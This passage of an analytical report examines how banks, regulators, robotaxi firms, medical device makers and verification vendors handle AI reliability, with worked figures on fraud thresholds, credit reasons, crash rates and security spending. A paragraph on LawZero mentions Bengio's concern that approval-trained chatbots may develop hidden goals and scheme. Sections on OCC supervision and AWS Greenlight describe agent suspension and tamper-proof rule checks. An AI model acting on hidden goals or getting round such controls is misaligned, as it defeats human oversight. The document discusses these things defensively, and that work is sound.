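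The example assumes that each model's sensitivity is fixed, but most fraud models score every payment, and the bank chooses the score at which to stop one. The bank could raise A's threshold until A also stops only 999 honest payments. If A then caught 850 frauds, it would be worth 415,010, and the bank should buy A and use it at that threshold. B is the better purchase only if A does worse than B at the same false-alarm rate, or if B is cheaper to run or easier to validate.

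### Stricter guidance for a regression than for a language model

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the model inventory, validation, limits on use and monitoring, but loosens them. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. They judge validation more by the rigour of the review than by the validators' place in the organisation. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

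The new guidance leaves out simple fixed rules, such as one that holds every transfer above 5,000 to a new recipient. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a fraud screen that uses regression but not a language-model agent doing the same job. Any burden of formal validation now falls on conventional statistical models, which are among the easiest to check.

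The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative tools remain subject to the general risk-management expectations that cover everything a bank does. But general expectations give a validator much less guidance. In an April bulletin, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for a review of whether the existing guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

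On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. The document uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of October 2026. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

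Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest covers tools that a person controls and that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers systems with a lot of autonomy that could affect customers or money. The OCC used AI to help write the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it. This would probably count as a low-risk use.

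Examiners may look most closely at payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release payments held on suspicion of fraud, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose vendor keeps updating it. Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a system have the information and authority to step in. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends that banks have procedures for suspending an agent and reversing the harm it has done, the counterpart of the old power to withdraw a model.

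Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A developer could still use it to anticipate what examiners will ask its customers.

### Giving a refused applicant a reason

Lenders have a firmer obligation when they turn down a consumer for credit. America's Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it require them to give the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

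A traditional scorecard makes it easy to explain why a lender refused an applicant. It awards points for each factor, so if an applicant loses 60 points for late payments, 35 for heavy use of existing credit and 10 for a recent change of address, the letter can list the factors in that order. In a more complex model the factors interact, so the lender needs a method for estimating how much each one contributed. A common method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages the effect of correcting each factor over every possible order of correcting them.

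Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, and its model gives 14% for an applicant with heavy debts and a new job. The figure would be 8% with ordinary debts, 9% with a longer-held job, and 5% with both. Changing the debts first lowers the figure by six percentage points, and then changing the job lowers it by three. In the opposite order, the job lowers it by five and the debts by four. Averaged over the two orders, the debts account for five points and the job for four, so the refusal letter lists the debts first. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the result from a sample. The result also depends on what the lender treats as ordinary.

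A language model that decided loan applications could write a fluent refusal letter, but the reasons in the letter might not be the ones that produced the decision. The lender could test this by changing a stated factor and running the application again. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the lender would have to repeat the test many times for every refusal. It is much simpler to have the language model extract figures from payslips and bank statements and have a conventional model calculate the credit score.

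The European Union's AI Act also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document their data and design, provide for logging and human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Lenders would then have a written accuracy figure, which sellers of AI rarely give them. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

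Data protection law already gives European applicants some protection. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling makes complex models harder to use than a scorecard, though it doesn't ban them.

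### Where banks let AI decide

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, published their latest AI survey in October 2026. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses, so the 2% is about two firms. The firms reported these figures themselves, and not all of them are banks.

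Most of the agents make recommendations and leave a person to decide and act. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers, but fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Financial Times report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. That presumably refers to newer systems, since trading firms have long let conventional algorithms place orders.

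Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that six used AI agents, HK01 reported. Those six used them mainly to find information, draft text, write software and run internal processes, with some trading-related work. The regulator wants controls to match an agent's permissions and possible impact, but does not ask for a person to approve every output.

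Credit and fraud are also common uses of AI, but the technology is often older than language models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts AI use at 58% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, behind customer support at 74%. These categories can include conventional machine learning, so the figures do not show how many firms use a language model to assess borrowers.

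The same ambiguity affects a survey of 300 bank leaders by FT Longitude, sponsored by the software companies SAS and Microsoft. All but one of the banks used some form of AI in credit and risk decisions, and 82% said they used generative AI for decision-making, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). A bank could give that answer even if its loan officers still make the decisions after reading an AI summary. By 2031, 76% of the leaders expect AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale.

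Their controls are not ready for that. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for "drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that exceeded its limits. Some 92% of the banks had at least one language model that had been developed or was running outside formal governance. SAS sells software for governing AI and benefits from alarming results, but British regulators found a similar weakness. British firms reported human approval and checks before launch much more often than continued monitoring afterwards.

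National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA, in its work with firms, found some had introduced AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, so nobody had a clear route for raising problems. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI. These firms had skipped the steps that SR 11-7 made routine for statistical models at American banks.

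Banks publish very little about how often their systems are wrong. One of the few public reversals came from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and cancelled the cuts. It had misjudged how much work the bot would save, but it did not give the bot's error rate. Better evidence may come from the FCA, which has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

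### What became of the finance specialist

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Bloomberg was betting that a model built for finance would beat a general one at financial work. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at JPMorgan, compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*

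| Task (score out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

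GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. The comparison is a little uneven because BloombergGPT's scores came from Bloomberg's own paper, and GPT-4's training data may have included some of the public test material. Still, small differences in method would not easily explain gaps as large as those in the first and last rows.

The last column makes a better case for specialisation. Far smaller models trained for a single job clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and names, and nearly matched it on tone. They were also fragile. The statistical method that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on agreements much like those in the test, and it scored 17 when trained on general text instead. A bank that buys such a model gets a dependable tool for one kind of document, but has to notice when the documents change.

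Those results are out of date, because today's general models are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023. Banks mostly build on outside models for reading, writing and code. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of industry respondents used internal systems built on external foundation models (large general-purpose models), and OpenAI was the most-used provider. In Britain, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. Foundation models made up 17% of uses in 2024, though the regulators changed the question in between. JPMorgan told CNBC in September 2025 that its internal portal, LLM Suite, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank with a portal like that can switch to another supplier's model and keep its own controls.

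Specialist models have done better with payment records, which outside developers mostly can't obtain. In May 2025 the payments company Stripe said a model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection of "card testing", in which criminals try out stolen card numbers, from 59% to 97% for large merchants. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has used a model trained on its customers' transactions to help set credit-card limits. Both companies were reporting on their own products. They adopted these narrow models because the models were more capable than the ones they replaced, so these cases don't show that buyers will accept less capability in exchange for reliability.

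### A strong model with few permissions

American supervisors give a bank little reason to buy a weaker language model. Under the OCC's approach, a bank can reduce the risk of a payment agent by removing its permission to make payments or by requiring a person's approval. Switching to a less capable model with the same permissions would help only if that model were easier to trace or explain. British firms already use capable models and limit what they are allowed to do in this way.

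Credit scoring is the clearest exception. The duty to give reasons favours models that a lender can inspect, which helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor found that decisions about people rely so heavily on simple statistical methods. Without that duty, many bankers might choose differently. In the FT Longitude survey, 63% said they would use a model they could not explain if it performed better than one they could. The law therefore creates demand for checkable models, but banks have used scorecards for decades, and a company that trains language models gains little if they continue to do so.

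Developers can win more new business by helping banks check models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that British firms using frontier models for cyber defence told regulators that the value they got depended less on the model itself than on the tools, data and controls around it. Banks negotiating AI contracts increasingly ask for audit rights, information about a model's limitations and terms for handling updates. A developer that supplied test results for each task would save each customer's validators a lot of work.

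For important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of the British respondents still relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, and only 24% said they had a deep technical understanding of third-party systems. As long as supervisors accept this, a vendor can win a bank's business with a good contract and a familiar name, and has less reason to measure its system's errors.

Even careful validation by each bank would miss failures that spread between banks. The three largest providers of models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that British firms reported, so one faulty update could lead several banks to misjudge their risks on the same day. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could come to manipulate prices by responding to one another. Each of those programs might pass its own bank's tests. A bank that paid for a different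 supplier to make the whole system safer would pay the full cost, while most of the benefit would go to its competitors and their customers.

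## Cars, medicine and verified software: businesses built on narrow, dependable systems

Banks tend to restrict what a capable general model can access. Robotaxi operators, medical device makers and developers of formally checked software have instead tried building the whole product around one job, with very different results.

### Waymo's streets and its crash figures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, but only in selected parts of certain cities. Its staff map the streets in detail first, and the cars carry radar and laser scanners as well as cameras. Customers travelling outside the service area have to find another ride. When the software can't resolve a situation, it can request advice from a remote worker, who doesn't steer the car.

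The service has grown quickly within those limits. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day.

Waymo argues that its cars are safe by comparing their crashes per mile with a human benchmark for surface streets. The crash reports come from the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The newsletter EVwire reports the company's results for more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. The counts in this table follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

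| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 48 | about 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployment | about 373 | about 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 862 | about 155 | 82% |

The 94% is based on only about three crashes. Even if the human rate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a journal paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Outsiders can check the crash counts against NHTSA's files, but the mileage comes from Waymo. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer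 claims for bodily injury.

Safety campaigners point out that an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. According to The Verge Today, Waymo replied that this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because an empty car can still injure people outside it. Hubbard's figures show that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. As a rough check, if half of all 220 million miles were empty and an empty car could never be in an injury crash, all 155 crashes would have happened on the other half. Human drivers would have had about 431 on those miles, so Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower.

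Deaths are harder to judge. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo will need several times as many miles before anyone can say much about fatal crashes.

The benefits reach people who never bought a ride. According to figures Waymo published in 2025, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. They don't choose which taxi a passenger orders, but an injured pedestrian can sue, and a regulator can take the cars off the road.

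Waymo has also had failures. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars whose software let them hit chains and gates, and that one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them. The software could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm. So many requests arrived together that cars stood in the road waiting, and Waymo suspended the service. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer. About 33 staff can keep up if the requests are evenly spread, but if all 1,000 arrive at once, the same staff need about an hour to clear them.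 A company selling a system that refers hard cases to people has to plan for the worst hour, because one event can make many cases hard at once.

### Who paid for Waymo's patience

Passengers have paid extra for Waymo. Obi, an app that compares fares, found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average in spring 2025, against $15.58 for Uber. By the end of the year the averages were $19.69 and $17.47, so the premium had fallen from 31% to 13%. That premium is closer to a price for dependability than anything on record for language models, though passengers may be paying for novelty or to ride without a stranger in the car.

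Investors, rather than those fares, have funded Waymo's careful approach. Google started the project in 2009, and the public could not ride without a safety driver until 2020. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost about $4.4 billion in 2024. In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, with Alphabet as the main backer. At $20 a ride, California's September rides brought in about $31 million, or $370 million over a year at that pace. The new investment equals more than 40 years of those fares, before expenses, though Waymo also earns money in other states and investors presumably expect demand to grow.

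Cruise, which started from a similar position, shows how much this matters. General Motors owned most of it, its cars also drove in mapped areas, and in August 2023 California's regulator allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic, as it was programmed to do in that case, and dragged her about 20 feet.

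Pulling over was a safety measure, and it would usually have been the cautious choice. A system that stops or hands over control when something goes wrong is only as safe as that fallback, so engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the driving.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying in part that the company had misrepresented safety information. An outside law firm found that Cruise's staff had shown officials a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The closure came fourteen months after the crash, so the crash alone did not end the business. Cruise had also lost its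 regulator's trust, and General Motors decided not to fund the years it would take to recover.

### Tesla without the driver

Tesla set out to build software that can drive almost anywhere using only cameras. It sells the software to car owners on the condition that they keep watching the road. Owners check the software's driving, much as a programmer reviews code before running it, so the product can sell without being reliable enough to drive unsupervised.

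Tesla narrowed its taxis' task when it made them driverless. They keep to low-speed streets and parking lots within fixed boundaries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. In the 43 crash reports on file for the service, the median speed before impact was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026.

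Human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes in 3.11 million miles at the rate implied by Waymo's figures, so having zero is a good result if the streets are comparable, though they probably aren't, given the speeds. The total also excludes miles driven with a safety monitor aboard, and Waymo covers more than 3.11 million miles in a week.

Tesla's earlier record, with monitors, looks worse. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, cites an estimate of one crash per 55,000 miles in the second half of 2025. The estimate is based on nine crashes and includes minor bumps, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's injury figures. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of many crashes as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote employee was driving in at least two of them, and that a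 five-mile trip in Dallas took a reporter nearly two hours.

The law affects competition between Tesla and Waymo. In early 2026 Tesla still had to keep human drivers in its Bay Area cars because California had not cleared it to run them unsupervised. Obi put Tesla's average fare there at about $8, less than half of Waymo's, but Tesla was also paying the drivers. It could not save that money, the main saving of a robotaxi, until it had satisfied the regulator. People who expect cheaper rivals to undercut careful developers assume that no such barrier exists.

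### Medical clearance for a stated use

A company that wants to sell a medical device in America tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the device's purpose and intended patients. Makers of most AI devices win clearance by showing that their product is as safe and effective as one already on sale for the same purpose. This process suits narrow products. A company can test software that looks for one eye disease against specialists' diagnoses, but a system that "helps with any medical question" has no fixed group of patients and no agreed set of right answers.

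In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It uses a particular camera to look for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in adults with diabetes. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. To meet pass marks set in advance, it had to detect at least 85% of the people with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 91%. It gave no result for about 4% of patients because it could not get a usable image. Neither the Pentagon nor the banking agencies have published a pass mark like this for a language model.

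Breast screening provides the largest test of software that withholds its opinion. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The software, from a company called Vara, does one of three things:

- If it is confident that a scan is normal, it labels it as normal.
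- If it is confident that a scan is suspicious, it stays silent unless the radiologist marks the scan as normal, and then asks for a second look.
- If it is unsure, it offers no assessment, and the radiologists read the scan as usual.

Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). The software issued about 4,000 alerts suggesting a second look. Radiologists acted on roughly a quarter of them and found 204 cancers, though a colleague reading the same scan might have caught some of these anyway. They also followed up some women whose scans the software had labelled normal, and found cancer in 20 of them.

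The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and the researchers' adjustments may not have fully corrected for differences between the cases. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. A randomised Swedish trial of another product supports the general finding. It assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system that sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The second group's scans needed 44% fewer readings. In the two years after screening, 1.55 women per 1,000 in that group were diagnosed with a cancer that screening had missed, against 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm.

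Hospitals using these products accepted a narrower range of uses without losing accuracy. The products are therefore a better purchase than the cautious System B at the refund desk, which made fewer silent errors but also gave fewer right answers.

### General assistants spread faster

Regulatory clearance has not made narrow medical AI devices widely used. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, most of them in radiology. Yet a study of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 found only about 67,000 for the most-used AI procedure, an analysis of the heart's arteries, and 15,000 for the next, diabetic eye screening. By contrast, 7,260 doctors in Kaiser Permanente's northern California medical group alone used an AI scribe in about 2.6 million visits in just over a year. A scribe listens to the consultation and uses a language model to draft the notes.

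The comparison is rough because the claims come from an earlier period, they omit patients outside the database, and hospitals use many cleared devices without billing for them separately. But the scribe's total is nearly 40 times that of the most-used procedure, and those differences probably don't explain all of the gap.

AI scribes have spread easily partly because they avoid regulatory review. The doctor reads and signs the note, so the seller doesn't claim to diagnose anything. American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for the advice themselves. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of doctors said they used AI in 2024, but only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Regulatory review gives narrow products an advantage in the decisions it covers, but it doesn't cover most of a doctor's paperwork.

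A cleared product can also run on a general model. In 2025 the FDA cleared a tool from the imaging company Aidoc that flags rib fractures, judging it on that stated use. The tool runs on a foundation model trained to support many others like it. If more companies follow, they will succeed in medicine through narrow claims and careful testing, and developers of large models could supply the underlying technology.

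### Software that acts only with a proof

Regulators test a device before it goes on sale, but formal verification can also check each action before it takes effect. Engineers supply a mathematical model of the process and a rule that it must obey. An AI system, which nobody needs to trust, proposes an action, and a small, trusted program checks for a proof that the action cannot break the rule. If there is no proof, the action doesn't happen and a simple backup takes over.

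Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a tank, which must never hold more than 100 litres. Water comes in at up to 3 litres a minute, the AI decides once a minute whether to keep the valve open, and the valve takes two minutes to close. If the tank holds *x* litres, another minute could add 3 litres and closing the valve could add 6 more. A checker therefore allows the valve to stay open only if *x* + 9 ≤ 100, so *x* can be at most 91. This rule guarantees that the tank will not overflow, however badly the AI behaves, but the proof assumes that the pipe delivers no more than 3 litres a minute. If it delivers 4, the tank could reach 103 litres.

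For a power grid or an aircraft, such a proof is much harder to find than to check. Engineers can have an AI system search for a certificate, such as a quantity that must fall at every step if the process is stable, and use a simple program to check it. For ordinary software, an American military research programme has already built verified components that withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including on a helicopter.

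Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to extend this approach to advanced AI. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that provides them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann says that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building verification tools and is due to end in late 2027.

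The reason for dropping the specialised AI supports those who expect more capable systems to win. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general models to gain many of the abilities he had planned to fund soon anyway. But a better general model also makes the checker more useful, because it can find more proofs, and engineers still don't have to trust the model.

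According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids, and now funds eight cybersecurity projects. One of the earlier teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and is building tools with industrial partners. The interviews are useful market research, but the programme still runs on grants.

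### A reasoning check that companies can buy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks. It put the product on general sale in August 2025 and charges for each request. A customer uploads a document, such as its rules on staff leave, and a language model translates the rules into formal logic. When a chatbot later answers a question about leave, a language model translates the answer into the same logical terms, and a solver checks whether the answer contradicts the rules.

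The translation can introduce errors, even though the solver's step is exact. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers, but the company doesn't guarantee that the service will catch every mistake. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says a fake doctor's note allows late homework. The check may accept this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service only reports problems, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block the answer.

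In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, which blocks an AI agent from using tools by default and checks each attempted use against rules the customer has approved. The checks run outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't change the rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines plans to check that its agents follow airline policy, and that the mortgage technology company LoanLogics wants a record of why each decision was made.

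AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, promoted Greenlight by pointing out that small errors compound. An error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps, he said in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (the figure is closer to 37%). Greenlight solves only part of that problem. An agent that refunds $80 instead of $60 breaks no rule if the limit is $200. If Greenlight blocks a forbidden step, the customer avoids the damage, but the task may still be unfinished. AWS accepts that a proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has described, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

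Greenlight is still a preview, and a company that plans to try it may not have agreed to pay. The older service has paying customers, but AWS has not published how much revenue it brings in. Both products show that a very large seller expects demand for checks, and it sells them to people who keep using the most capable models.

### LawZero and an AI without goals

Many harms are too vague to write as logical rules. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to build a checker for these harms. Its "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

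An ordinary chatbot learns to imitate people and then to win their approval, which Bengio thinks can give it hidden goals. Scientist AI is meant to be non-agentic, so that it predicts events without trying to influence them. Its training distinguishes what people claim from what is true, and never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous, scheming AI. LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, which would mean that making the system safe does not require giving up performance.

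The argument does not cover misuse, larger agents built on the predictor, or honest mistakes, which are what most customers would worry about. If a hospital wanted to block any action with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm, LawZero would have to show that the predictor is accurate at that level. That would take about 30,000 approved actions in a row without harm, across varied cases.

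LawZero has been good at raising money but does not yet have a settled product. It started with $30 million, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million more. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* attributes C$150 million of this to Canada and €100 million to Germany. In July, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero had about 40 staff, who were working first on a guardrail for other companies' models. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that they would celebrate if rivals became so safe that nobody bought it. An organisation with that aim can go years without customers, so its funding is better evidence of what governments want to exist than of what companies will buy.

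### What the successful cases have in common

| | Job | How outsiders can count failures | Permission before sale | Who paid while it developed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Rides in mapped areas | Crashes per mile | State permits in California | Alphabet and other investors | Paid rides, still expanding |
| Cruise | Rides in mapped areas | Crashes per mile | State permits, later suspended | Mainly General Motors | Closed |
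| Breast-screening software | Reading one kind of scan | Cancers found and missed | Clearance for a stated use | Private investors | In clinical use |
| AWS's reasoning checks | Rules the customer writes | No public count | None specific to the product | Amazon | On sale, revenue unpublished |
| Scientist AI | Not settled | No public count yet | None yet | Donors and governments | Research |

A system with a narrow job has a measurable failure rate. Waymo can calculate crashes per mile and a hospital can calculate missed cancers per woman screened, so a regulator or buyer can compare the result with human performance. A general chatbot has no comparable rate because nobody agrees on what counts as one unit of its work. A language-model developer could get closer to one by choosing a single job, such as checking drug doses, and publishing the model's errors per thousand cases.

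The need for legal approval keeps out rivals who have skipped the testing, which explains much of why testing pays in driving and diagnosis. AWS can sell its checks without such a requirement, but there is no public evidence yet that those sales are large. Approval is also not enough to secure a business. Cruise had a narrow job, measurable failures and a permit, but it lost the permit after regulators stopped believing what it told them.

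The hardest condition for a young company to meet is having an owner who can wait years for a product. IDx, which made the eye-screening system, began in 2010 and took eight years to win authorisation. Google's car project took eleven years to carry the public without a driver. A developer that has to show investors a new model every few months would struggle to spend that long on a single job, even if buyers were waiting.

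## How demands for reliability become guardrails, and what they leave out

A company that can't wait years for a specialist system can buy a general one and limit what it can access. How strict those limits are depends largely on how much the company expects to lose if something goes wrong. Some of the pressure to prevent such losses reaches developers through contracts, courts, insurers and new laws.

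### Why a firm might use a better system less

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that has to decide how widely to deploy an AI system, *a*, and how much to spend on securing it, *d*. The firm's profit is:

(*t* + *m*)*a* − *a*²/2 − [*a*/(*a* + *d*)]·*Lat* − *d*

Here *t* is the system's capability, *m* is the firm's readiness to use AI, and *L* is the severity of a break-in (in earlier sections, *L* was the cost of a silent error). The first term is what the firm earns from the system, and *a*²/2 is the growing difficulty of spreading it through more of the business. The expected loss from attackers is the chance that they get in, *a*/(*a* + *d*), multiplied by the damage they could then do, *Lat*. The firm also spends *d* on security.

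For any given level of deployment, the firm should keep adding security until the next unit saves exactly one unit of expected loss. That saving is *Lta*²/(*a* + *d*)², and setting it equal to 1 gives *d* = *a*(√(*Lt*) − 1). The chance of a break-in is then 1/√(*Lt*), and losses and security together cost *a*(2√(*Lt*) − 1). Profit becomes (*t* + *m* + 1 − 2√(*Lt*))*a* − *a*²/2, which is highest when:

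*a* = *t* + *m* + 1 − 2√(*Lt*)

This is Choi's formula for when *Lt* is at least 1. Below 1, security spending does not pay for itself. The table uses *L* = 4 and *m* = 5.

| Capability (*t*) | Best deployment if break-ins were impossible | Best deployment | Security spending | Chance of a break-in | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
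| 9 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 1 in 6 | 4.5 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm cuts deployment by a third and loses more than half its profit. The security burden grows faster than the benefits until *t* reaches *L*, and more slowly after that. A firm that already has the weakest system should refuse the middle one, and would gain only by upgrading to a system with capability above 9. Unlike in the refund-desk example, the older, less capable system can be the better choice here even if it doesn't make fewer mistakes.

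The result depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable systems more authority exposure. Damage rises with *t* only because they do this and their controls have not kept up. If the firm could keep every system's access at the level of the weakest one, capability would drop out of the damage term, and the best deployment would be *t* + *m* + 1 − 2√*L*. With the same figures, that is 3, 6 and 11, so the firm would use each better system more.

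That calculation makes access limits look better than they are, because it assumes that a system earns just as much with less access. For example, an agent can't settle passengers' refunds if it can't open their bookings. Choi also leaves out attackers who adapt, AI that helps defenders, and rivals whose upgrades might push a firm into making an unprofitable upgrade of its own.

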